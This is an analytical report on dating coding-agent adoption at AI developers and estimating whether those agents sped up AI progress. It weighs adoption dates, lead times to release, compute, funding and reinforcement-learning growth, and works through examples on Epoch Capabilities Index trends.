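| Anthropic: first prototype | Autumn 2024 | Platformer | Fair; one person's memory, no exact date |
| Anthropic: wide internal use | November or December 2024 | Platformer, Versolexis | Fair; both accounts come from Cherny |
| Anthropic: public launch | 24 February 2025 | Willison | High; written the same day |
| Anthropic: about half of merged code | About October 2025 | Redwood Research | Low; partly private conversations |
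| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Anthropic | Fair; the company's own count, with a definition |
| Google: over 25% of new code | October 2024 | Pichai | High for the statement, low as evidence of agent use |
| Google: 75% of new code | April 2026 | Google | Low as evidence of agent use; mix of tools unknown |
| OpenAI: public launch of the Codex agent | 16 May 2025 | OpenAI | High |
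| OpenAI: just over half of engineers | July 2025 | OpenAI | Fair; reported three months later |

In the table, majority use at OpenAI came roughly eight months after wide use at Anthropic. If that gap is real, OpenAI could serve as a comparison for Anthropic during those months. But OpenAI's engineers may have used other agents before Codex, and neither company has said how often someone must use an agent to count as a user.

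### Staff can get new models first

A public launch date can also be wrong for a new model, because staff may already be using it in their existing coding agent before its release. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff about their work with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet released. In its charts of internal coding, the company marks the start of "internal access" to the model separately from its release.

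The gap seems to have grown since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's review covered three unreleased models. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in their work. An analyst who dated improvements in the company's agents from its public releases would have missed all three.

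### What a wrong date does to the result

Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, but Fortune (2026) gave the date as February 2024, seven months before Cherny joined the company. An analyst who used Fortune's date could wrongly conclude that Claude Code came out two months before the industry-wide speed-up, which Epoch AI's best estimate places in April 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up ends in August 2024, before Cherny started at Anthropic.

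A wrong date can also make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a company's score rises 10 points a year before it adopts agents and 16 points a year afterwards, and the analyst has two years of data on each side. Dating adoption a year too early puts one of the slow years into the "after" period. The average yearly gain in that period falls to (10 + 16 + 16)/3 = 14, and the estimated change falls from 6 points to 4. Dating adoption a year too late also reduces the estimate to 4, because one of the fast years raises the "before" average from 10 to 12. With noisy scores and few models, an analyst could easily miss a change of 4 points.

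When an analyst combines data from several companies, dating some adoptions too early and others too late can make a sudden speed-up look gradual. Suppose two companies each speed up by 6 points a year on the day they adopt coding agents, but the analyst dates one adoption six months early and the other six months late. When the two series are lined up by recorded adoption date, their average speeds up by 3 points a year six months before that date and by another 3 six months after it. The first increase looks like an anticipation effect, even though neither company changed anything before adopting.

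### Adoption is a rising dose

Even correct dates would leave a problem, because a single date treats adoption as sudden when it was gradual. In the survey published in 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Agents also took on harder work. Within six months, the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed a person's input rose from about 10 to about 20, and the share of its use that went to building new features rose from 14% to 37%.

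The survey is rough evidence. Anthropic's August 2025 questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to recall their use of "Claude/other AI tools" twelve months earlier, so the 28% refers to August 2024. Claude Code did not exist then, so the figure must describe chatbots and other tools. People answered by choosing a band, such as 0–20% or 20–40%. If Anthropic calculated the average from the midpoint of each band, the true figure could be up to 10 points higher or lower, even if everyone's memory was perfect. The form also asked for each person's name, and some employees may have been reluctant to tell Anthropic that they rarely used its product.

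The simplest way to allow for gradual adoption is to replace the switch with a dose. Let D(t) be the intensity of use at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for full use. The yearly rate of progress is then

b + c·D(t)

where b is the rate without agents and c is the extra progress per year at full use. Suppose c is 6 points a year and D rises steadily from 0 to 1 over two years. The total gain from agents is then 1.5 points after one year and 6 points after two. If everyone had adopted fully on the first day, the gains would have been 6 and 12. After the two years, progress follows a straight line again, and extending that line backwards makes it meet the old trend one year after adoption began. Someone looking for a single bend could therefore date adoption a year late, despite having perfect data on progress.

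The timing of the rise in D also depends heavily on what the analyst chooses to measure. If D counted the people who had tried the agent, most of its rise at Anthropic would fall in late 2024. Using Claude's share of merged code instead would put the halfway point at about October 2025, if Redwood's estimate was right.

Spending gives a much later date. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports figures from an amended version of the share filing. The value of Claude use inside the company, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April it has exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares. At a steady pace, the value would have roughly doubled every month, reaching half of September's level only in August. The share of code could not have risen this much, because it was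 probably over half at the start of the year and cannot exceed 100%.

The effect on research may not grow in proportion to use. Spending probably covers tasks other than coding, such as producing training data and running tests, and the 250th hour of an agent's work may be worth far less than the first. An analyst would have to decide in advance whether to use spending itself or something that grows more slowly, such as its logarithm.

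### Better models also lead to more use

Adoption of coding agents and AI progress could rise together even if the agents did nothing to speed up research, because better models get used more. Suppose Anthropic's models improved only because the company bought more computing power. Staff would trust the better models with more work, so Claude would write a larger share of the company's code.

There is good evidence that better models increase the use of coding agents. Employees in the 2025 survey said the line between what they delegated and what they kept was a "moving target" that shifted as models improved. According to Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026) reports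 that Cherny last wrote code by hand in November 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He may have stopped because the new model was good enough, though one enthusiast's habits can't show what happened across the company.

Coding agents could also be speeding up progress, even if better models lead people to use agents more. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next. A regression of progress on agent use in the same month would combine both effects in its estimate of how much agents speed up progress. Using data on agent use from several months earlier helps, because a future model can't have caused past use. But a large training programme could still bias the estimate by improving both this year's model, which would increase agent use, and next year's model.

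The ideal event for dating the effect of coding agents would give people a new agent without a new model. Anthropic's internal release of Claude Code in late 2024 comes closest. Cherny built the tool on the same public interface to Claude that customers used, and he believed the model could already do things that nobody had built a product for. But Anthropic had released an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, around the time he was developing the tool. The public launch in February 2025 is a much worse choice because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on the same day.

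The late 2024 release is also where an effect would be hardest to see. Claude was still writing only a few percent of merged code, so any gain in research speed was probably small. By the time developers used the agent heavily enough to speed up research noticeably, its underlying model had changed several times.

### Records that would settle the dates

Anthropic has at least some of the records it would take to date adoption properly. Amodei saw a chart of daily users in 2024, and the company has since counted merged lines, agent sessions and the value of internal use. The most useful publication would be a monthly series for each research team, going back to the middle of 2024 and covering:

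- the number of people using any coding agent, including other companies' products
- the amount of agent use, in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or at customer prices
- the share of merged code from agents, separate from autocomplete, with a fixed definition
- the date on which the team got access to each new model, released or not

Google and OpenAI could do the same. At Google, separating autocomplete from agents would matter most, along with figures for Google DeepMind alone.

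Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic publish its share of AI-written code in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, because Redwood trusts specific claims in system cards more than remarks in interviews. Anthropic said that it redacted evidence from METR's 2026 review to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for current research methods, but a count of Claude Code users from December 2024 seems unlikely to help a competitor. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish said that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, which would be an obvious place to include such figures.

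The 2026 disclosure rules that come closest do not require AI developers to report when their staff began using coding agents or how much code the agents write. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a share filing, which gives Anthropic's recent figures more weight than a remark on a podcast, but it does not require AI developers to report their use of coding agents month by month.

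## How long an effect would take to reach a released model

Even with perfect records of when developers adopted coding agents, an analyst would need to know how soon faster research could raise a model's scores. The delay depends on the kind of work. A change to the last stage of training might reach users within weeks, while a change to the first stage may have to wait for the company's next large model.

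### From an idea to a release

AI developers usually test an idea on small models first, because a full-size training run costs too much to repeat for every idea. A team with a new way of filtering training data, for example, might compare small models trained with and without it, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes. If the method still improves the larger models, the company can include it in its next main training run.

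The main training run, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior and improves particular skills, partly through reinforcement learning. Finally, the company tests the model for safety and releases it.

AI developers don't routinely publish how long a model spent in each of these stages, and the time spent on small experiments is especially unclear. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) wrote that pretraining the most powerful models took several months of continuous work by large data centres, and that post-training was far shorter but getting longer. METR reports that it received an early version of GPT-4.5 for safety testing a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025, though OpenAI may have started its own tests well before that.

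Coding agents can shorten some of this work much more than the rest. If an experiment takes one week to program and three weeks to run, an agent that cuts the programming to a day reduces the total from 28 days to 22, or by about a fifth. The team could program more experiments in the time saved, but it would also need computing power to run them. Eth and Davidson discuss this limit for a future in which AI does all the research, and a milder version applies to people working with agents.

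An idea that passes its tests may also have to wait for the next large pretraining run. If a company starts one every six months, the wait ranges from almost nothing to almost six months, with an average of three. Two months of experiments, three of waiting, three of pretraining and one of post-training and testing would make a lead time of nine months. That breakdown is only an illustration, but it shows that nine months is a reasonable guess for work that depends on pretraining.

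This delay adds to the time people take to get the full benefit of an agent. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, programmers' output doubled only after about nine months of AI use. If researchers at an AI developer took equally long, and their work then took nine months to reach a released model, the full effect would appear about a year and a half after adoption.

### Work that doesn't wait for pretraining

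Some improvements need no training. Eth and Davidson give the examples of better prompts and better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. Claude Code is scaffolding, and Anthropic can improve it without changing the model. Customers may notice the difference within days, but the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not change, because improvements to Claude Code can't affect scores on benchmarks that are run without it.

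Post-training is the fastest route to a higher model score. Epoch AI lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated between April and June 2025, with ECI scores of 144.0, 142.5 and 146.2. The shared name suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google reworked one pretrained model. The differences are small compared with the errors in the scores, so even if new methods reached users within weeks, their effect would be hard to see in the ECI.

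Short gaps between releases don't prove that lead times are short. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 four weeks apart in late 2025, too close together to fit several months of pretraining between them. But the company could have reused an earlier pretrained model or worked on both models at once.

The fast route became more important as reinforcement learning spread. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% in October. It attributed this and similar gains to progress made "largely without the need for larger training runs". A company could still have pretrained a new model of the same size, so the finding doesn't show that the gains were made without new pretraining, but it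 makes a lead time of less than nine months more plausible for part of the work.

When research reaches models by a mixture of routes, some slower than others, a sudden speed-up in research affects the models in steps. Suppose agents make all research 20% faster at a company whose score has been rising by 15.5 points a year. If half of the research reaches models after one month and half after eleven, the score's growth rate rises by 1.55 points a year after one month and by another 1.55 after eleven. Someone searching for a single bend could easily miss the first step and date the effect to almost a year after adoption.

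Lead times make coding agents an even less likely cause of the 2024 speed-up, because much of the research behind models released that spring must date from 2023. Anthropic's speed-up from about October 2025 is harder to judge. If Redwood Research was right, Claude was writing about half of the company's merged code by then. With a nine-month lead time, research done at that level of use would reach released models only from about July 2026. Agents could therefore explain the October 2025 speed-up only if lighter use earlier in the year was enough, or if the gains came through post-training and other work that reaches models sooner.

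The lead time can also change. Eth and Davidson point out that companies choose how long a training run lasts, based on the price of computing power and the value of finishing early. For example, a company that made training 30 times more efficient could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

While a company's lead time is shrinking, its research appears to speed up. Suppose the lead time falls steadily from nine months to six over a year. Together, the models released that year incorporate 15 months of new research, so progress appears 25% faster even if nobody is working faster. Once the lead time stops falling, progress returns to its old rate, although the models remain three months ahead of where they would have been. An analyst with only a year of data could mistake the temporary speedup for a lasting one.

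### Why training-completion dates are better

Most public trends use a model's release date. The date its training finished is better for this purpose, because a company can hold back a finished model for reasons unrelated to the speed of its research. It may want more safety tests, lack the computing power to serve customers, or be waiting for a rival's launch.

If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it is the same for every model, a bend in the trend appears later by release date but stays the same size. A changing delay is a bigger problem because it can also change the bend's apparent size. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and another the following January, and the second scores 19.4 points higher. That is 25% faster than a trend of 15.5 points a year. If the company releases the first model after one month and the second after four, the releases are 15 months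 apart, and progress by release date is 15.5 points a year, no faster than the trend.

A shorter wait between research and release can also make progress look faster than it is. If the wait fell from four months to one while research continued at its old pace, a year's progress would appear in releases only nine months apart, and the trend would seem to have sped up by a third.

Differences in the delay between training and release distort the measured pace most when an analyst compares two models released close together. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* measured the progress between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview two months later. It converted the difference in ECI into 2.86 doublings of METR's 50% time horizon, which would take the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. Suppose Anthropic had finished training Opus 4.6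 three months before releasing it, and Mythos Preview one month before announcing it. The models would then be four months apart, and eight months of progress in that time would be twice the usual pace instead of four times.

A company can have a model for months before releasing it. Going by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic's Model 2 had been unreleased for at least three months when METR published its review on 5 November 2026. Release dates also leave out any model that a company never releases. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models.

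Using training-completion dates requires a fixed definition of "finished", because a company can continue post-training a model after its main run ends. For a new pretraining method, the run's start date would be even more useful, because the company had to choose the method by then. Outsiders seldom learn either date, and they can't test an unreleased model themselves.

### A worked example of detection

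Suppose a company's models improve by 15.5 ECI points a year, roughly the industry's recent pace. The company adopts coding agents in February 2025, and nine months later the agents raise that rate all at once. How long could the effect stay hidden before the company's models move clearly above the old trend?

The answer depends on the errors in the scores. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.03 and a 90% interval from 148.95 to 156.95. Half the width of that interval is 4 points, so suppose the extra progress has to exceed 4 points before anyone can be confident of it. If agents speed up progress by a fraction s, the waiting time in years after the nine-month lag is

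4 / (15.5·s)

| Speed-up | Extra points a year | Time after the lag | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.55 | 2.6 years | June 2028 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.3 years | March 2027 |
| 50% | 7.75 | 6 months | May 2026 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 15.5 | 3 months | February 2026 |

By November 2026, a year after the lag ends, only a speed-up of more than about 26% would have passed the threshold. If no break has appeared by then, that would count against a doubling of the rate of progress, which should have been visible for most of the year, but it wouldn't rule out a modest speed-up. If the lag were 15 months, there would be only half a year of faster progress by then, and even a 50% speed-up would fall just short of the threshold.

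The four-point threshold is a rule of thumb, and other reasonable choices give different waiting times. GPT-5.1 has a much narrower interval, from 148.79 to 152.00. With half that width, 1.6 points, as the threshold, a 10% speed-up would show after about a year. Averaging four models' scores would halve the uncertainty and all the waiting times in the table if the models' errors were independent. But the models take many of the same benchmarks, so they probably share some errors, which would make the gain smaller.

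The example also assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, which makes detection look easier than it is. Epoch AI's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the early part of the trend is especially uncertain. If the old slope could be wrong by 1.5 points a year in either direction, the possible error in projecting the old trend forward would grow almost as fast as the extra progress from a 10% speed-up, so waiting longer would hardly help. Gradual adoption would delay detection further.

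### Effects before adoption

If an AI developer changes its plans because it expects agents to be useful, the change can affect its models before the agents could. This anticipation effect also distorts the earlier trend, which is the analyst's baseline for measuring later progress.

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied this problem in US states that limited punitive damages in lawsuits. The limits reduced doctors' legal risk, and the number of doctors rose after states introduced them, but it had started to rise several years earlier. Researchers usually take this as a sign that states adopted the policy in response to the trend, or that something else caused both. Malani and Reif argued that doctors might also have expected the limits, since newspapers had discussed them years in advance.

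They describe the outcome in period t as

yₜ = λ₀·dₜ + Σⱼ λⱼ·Eₜ[dₜ₊ⱼ] + eₜ

Here dₜ is 1 when the policy is in force and 0 otherwise, and Eₜ[dₜ₊ⱼ] is what people in period t expect about the policy j periods later. The coefficient λ₀ is the effect of having the policy now, each λⱼ is the effect of expecting it j periods ahead, and eₜ is noise. An ordinary before-and-after study leaves out the expectations. If people respond to them in the same direction as to the policy, part of the change happens before the start date, and the study underestimates the effect.

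Malani and Reif estimated that the limits raised the number of doctors by 1.1% when they ignored anticipation, and by 1.5% to 2.6% when they allowed for it. When they allowed for it, they also found gains of 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before the limits began. The higher estimates depend on reading this early rise as anticipation, and Malani and Reif had no test that could cleanly separate anticipation from the other explanations.

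Early orders of computing power could produce the same bias at an AI developer. Suppose a company's score normally rises 10 points a year. The company buys extra chips because it expects agents to generate many more experiments, and progress rises to 12 points a year. After the company adopts agents, progress rises to 16. An analyst whose data begin after the chips arrive would put the effect at 4 points a year instead of 6. If the company had simply bought chips earlier than planned, progress after adoption would also be slower, which would lower the estimate further.

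If a company gets more chips after adopting agents, an estimate of how much the agents themselves speed up research will be too high, because it will include the speedup from the chips. An estimate of the total effect of deciding to use agents might include the chips, provided the company bought them because of the agents.

Changes in hiring can bias the estimate in either direction. A company that expects agents to take over routine programming might stop hiring engineers some months before it adopts them. If this slows its research, the trend before adoption will be too flat, and the agents will look more effective than they are. A company might instead recruit extra researchers early to make use of the agents' output, which would steepen the trend before adoption and make the agents look less effective.

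Deferring projects until a better agent arrives exaggerates the agent's benefit, because it lowers output before adoption and raises it afterwards. Suppose a team finishes 10 projects a month and agents make no difference to its speed. For three months before a better agent arrives, the team postpones 2 projects a month, then completes all 6 over the following three months. Its output rises from 8 projects a month before adoption to 12 afterwards, an apparent gain of 50%. But its total over the six months is 60 projects, the same as it would have been without the agent.

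Economists often deal with a dip before an event by comparing later outcomes with those from before the dip. That would help here, but the apparent gain would still be 20%, because the postponed projects raise output after adoption. Malani and Reif also warn against removing a dip that the event itself caused. They cite landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law meant to protect those species could restrict development there. A study that excluded the earlier killings would leave out part of the law's effect. Likewise, if a team postpones useful work while waiting for an agent, an estimate of the agent's benefit should subtract the loss from the delay.

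A developer may also train its models to be better at coding because it plans to use them in its own research. If this raises the ECI before the developer adopts agents widely, the trend before adoption looks steeper and the estimated effect is too low. If the improved model arrives at the same time as the agents, its higher score looks like a result of faster research and the estimated effect is too high. Training for coding might also take effort away from other skills the index covers, which would lower the score.

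This last case is harder to correct because the better coding model both encourages staff to use agents and raises the score directly. Malani and Reif found that when adoption and the outcome share a cause, or when anticipation works against the later effect, the direction of the bias can't be known in general.

These problems could exist even if the trend before adoption were flat. Early chip orders and deferred projects could cancel each other out, and tests for earlier trends often miss real ones, as Roth warned in *Pretest with Caution*. Company records would be more useful, especially those showing when a company ordered chips, changed its hiring plans or postponed projects. An analyst could then start the comparison before the company began preparing for agents. But expectations of better coding tools grew over several years, so there may be no clear starting date, and going back further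 means relying on older, less certain ECI scores.

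## Funding, computing power and training methods that changed in the same months

Even companies that didn't prepare for coding agents were changing in other ways while they adopted them. Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers raised far more money, opened larger computing clusters and put much more effort into reinforcement learning. The table lists these changes beside the adoption dates. Most of the funding and cluster dates come from company announcements, but the date for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, comes from a post by the company's founder, Elon Musk.

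| Period | Money | Computing power | Training methods | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2024 | | Colossus starts up with 100,000 chips | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model | |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion; Amazon puts a further $4 billion into Anthropic | | OpenAI releases the full o1 | Claude Code spreads inside Anthropic |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion; OpenAI announces a $40 billion round | | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model | Claude Code launches publicly |
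| Apr–Jun 2025 | | | OpenAI releases o3 | OpenAI launches the Codex agent |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | OpenAI begins early training work at a new site in Abilene, Texas | xAI releases Grok 4 | Over half of OpenAI's engineers use Codex |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | | Amazon reports that Project Rainier, a cluster Anthropic uses, is fully running | | Claude may write about half of Anthropic's merged code |
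| Jan–Apr 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | Chip rental prices rise by about 30% | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | The value of Claude use inside Anthropic passes staff costs |

New funding takes time to affect research because a developer must first turn it into working chips, and OpenAI was due to receive most of its $40 billion late in 2025. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, but they were due to come online in 2026, too late to explain a speed-up that began in autumn 2025. Project Rainier, with nearly 500,000 chips, is a more plausible explanation because Anthropic was already using it.

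### Steady growth and a change in growth

An input such as funding or computing power can grow very fast for years without speeding up AI progress, so large growth figures alone don't show that it caused an acceleration.

Benchmark scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time a developer multiplies its computing power by ten. If each tenfold increase adds k points, and computing power starts at C₀ and grows g-fold every year, the score after t years is

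y = a + k·log₁₀(C₀·gᵗ) = a + k·log₁₀(C₀) + k·log₁₀(g)·t

This is a straight line with a slope of k·log₁₀(g). Suppose k is 10 points and computing power quadruples every year. The score then rises by about 6 points a year for as long as that continues, even though the company adds more chips each year than in all earlier years combined. A one-time doubling of computing power on top of this growth raises the score by 3 points but leaves the slope at 6 points a year. The slope changes only if the growth rate does. With tenfold growth every year, it would be 10 points a year.

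The same reasoning applies to researchers and experiments only if further gains keep getting harder to find, so that a company needs ever more experiments to keep progressing at the same rate. If every experiment taught researchers as much as the last, running more of them each year would make progress accelerate. The trend was fairly steady before 2024, when inputs were already growing fast, which suggests that gains were getting harder to find in roughly this way.

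The growth of an industry's total revenue can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If a company with revenue of 100 grows 3.5-fold a year and another with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. Some of the apparent acceleration in revenue could therefore come from Anthropic's growing share.

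### Which inputs changed pace

The public record shows no clear change in the growth of total training compute, meaning all the computation used to train a model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts growth at about four times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 forecast of AI progress, cites a historical rate of three to four times a year. Growth in pretraining compute, one part of the total, may have slowed, since *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* describes the scaling of pretraining as having stalled by late 2024.

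A single model can still depart from the trend. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which may mean it was about five times larger. He suggests that Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't keep repeating. In the formula above, that would produce a one-time jump without changing the slope. Someone who saw only the models just before and after the jump could easily mistake it for a faster trend. The price is weak evidence of size, though, because companies also charge more when demand is high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up as a whole.

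Much less is known about compute for experiments. Epoch AI found no information on research costs, even from the developers that publish most about their training. It pointed out that testing which problems and rewards work best could take far more computing power than the final training run. A company could move chips from training to experiments without buying more, and outsiders could not see it. Experiment compute may have started growing at a different rate, but no public figures show when or by how much.

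Research staff numbers are similarly hard to track. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would triple its workforce outside the United States, but the aim was to serve business customers there, so the plan is little help in estimating how many people work on improving its models. METR saw Anthropic's headcount and data linking progress to particular staff, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but neither is public in detail.

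Of the four inputs, only reinforcement-learning compute has good public evidence of a change. A chart from OpenAI's o3 launch shows ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the two models four months apart. At that pace, reinforcement-learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, compared with fourfold for total training compute.

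### A temporary speed-up from a low base

Reinforcement learning could grow that quickly because developers initially spent so little on it. Epoch AI reports an estimate of about $1 million for this stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the share was under 1%. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions.

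Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, set out in October 2025 why this could not last. His argument is easiest to follow with pretraining fixed at 100 units of compute:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

In each row, reinforcement learning increases tenfold, so performance improves by a roughly similar amount. The first increase adds almost nothing to the total cost of training, but the last requires the company to pay for more than five times as much training in total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

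This implies a slowdown. Growing tenfold every four months means three tenfold steps a year, while growing fourfold a year means only 0.6 of a step, so reinforcement learning's contribution to progress would fall by 80%. Suppose models were improving by 8 ECI points a year before reinforcement learning took off, and each tenfold step adds 2.5 points. Progress would rise to 15.5 points a year during the fast-growth phase, then fall to 9.5. Nobody has measured the gain per step; 2.5 is the value that makes the 15.5 match the industry's recent pace.

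Models would keep the gains from a temporary speedup. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates the effect of a two-year period in which time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every 7. By the end, horizons are about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, which is roughly two extra years of progress at the old pace. Growth then returns to the old rate from that higher level.

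Forecasts were fairly close on when developers would no longer be able to scale up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total training compute. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that reinforcement learning might catch up with total training compute within about a year. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 that July suggested xAI had already spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level, but could scale up reinforcement learning only about tenfold more before total compute rose substantially. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

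If coding agents caused a speed-up, it should instead last, and probably grow, as people gave them more work, so results from late 2026 onwards are more informative than another look at 2024. METR found that Anthropic's models were still improving at the faster rate in October 2026, which counts against an early end to cheap growth in reinforcement learning at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against a later end, since a company that started large-scale reinforcement learning later would also run out of cheap growth later.

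Ord's numbers are rough because he read the relationship between compute and performance mainly from OpenAI's charts of scores in a mathematics competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of one of them. His argument also assumes that reinforcement learning stays about as inefficient as it was. Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of the gains came from better data and algorithms, in which case progress might stay fast after compute growth slowed. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes o1 as an algorithmic advance that did not need much more training compute. On the other hand, compute growth could stop before money runs short if companies can't find enough suitable problems to train on.

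The new training method also changed what a benchmark score measures. Ord found that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from letting them write much longer chains of reasoning before answering, around 30 times longer in one comparison. This uses more inference compute, the computing power needed to run a model after training. A company's scores can therefore rise sharply without its research speeding up.

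### Agents as users of computing power

Computing power and coding agents are rival explanations for faster AI progress, but they overlap because agents run on the same kinds of chips that developers need for research.

Coding agents can use a lot of computing power. The value of Claude use inside Anthropic passed staff costs in April 2026. That value may include a profit margin, but it still suggests that agents were no longer a minor expense. If a research team has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month and its agents use a fifth of it, the team can run only 80 experiments. Each then has to be 25% more useful to produce the same total benefit. If the company buys more chips to replace that computing power, its spending on computing power rises when it adopts agents.

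Agents help researchers program extra experiments, which also need chips. Some agents may save computing power, for example by writing faster training software. A company can then do more research with the same hardware, an improvement that can't be measured by counting its chips.

A regression that holds computing power constant leaves out any benefit from the extra experiments that agents launched, while one that ignores computing power attributes to agents the progress that came from chips the company would have bought anyway. It would help to have separate monthly figures for the computing power used to run agents, the experiments agents launched and all other experiments. METR had access to Anthropic's spending on running agents over time, but those figures are not public.

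Crediting agents with gains that came from extra computing power could greatly overstate their effect, because research depends heavily on compute. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress only about 1.2 times, since they would still be waiting for compute. If researcher productivity and compute were the only two inputs, and doubling both doubled the pace of progress, his estimate would imply that doubling experiment compute beyond its usual growth speeds up progress about 1.5 times. An analyst who attributed that gain to agents would conclude that they had made researchers three times as productive.

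Coding agents may have made experiments more expensive even for AI developers that don't use them, if those developers rent their chips. According to Todd, chip rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by about 30% in four months of 2026. He wondered whether demand for Claude Code and similar products was responsible.

### Two causes in one quarter

Epoch AI faced this problem when it examined the 2024 speed-up. Progress was faster among reasoning models, but Epoch AI noted that more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

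A hypothetical example shows how little an analyst can learn from a few model releases. A company begins large-scale reinforcement learning on 1 July and gives its researchers coding agents on 1 October. It releases a model that day and every three months afterwards. The example assumes that both changes affect new models immediately and that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. The table shows how far above that trend each model would be under three explanations.

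| Months after 1 July | Reinforcement learning adds 6 points a year | Agents add 8 points a year | Reinforcement learning adds 3, agents add 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.75 |

The first two explanations' predictions never differ by more than 1.5 points, while a single ECI score can easily be wrong by 4. If the errors are independent and about 90% of them are under 4 points, choosing whichever of the two explanations fits better would give the right answer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The mixed explanation and all other possible mixtures are even harder to rule out.

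More releases of the same kind improve the analyst's accuracy slowly. To choose the correct explanation 95% of the time, the analyst would need about 17 companies with the same pattern of dates. Waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because both explanations soon predict steady growth above the old trend, and a slightly larger effect from agents can offset their later start.

The two effects are much easier to separate when companies have different start dates. Suppose company X begins reinforcement learning a year before it adopts agents, and company Y does the two in the opposite order. If only reinforcement learning matters, after the first year X is 6 points above its old trend and Y is still on its own. If only agents matter, Y is 8 points above its trend and X is still on its own. These differences are large enough to see despite errors of several points.

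OpenAI and Anthropic are both surprisingly close to this example. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, about ten months before just over half its engineers were using Codex. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Code widely two or three months before the company released its first reasoning model. The order differs, but the gap at Anthropic is about as short as the one in the example, so the two causes can't be separated using Anthropic's history alone.

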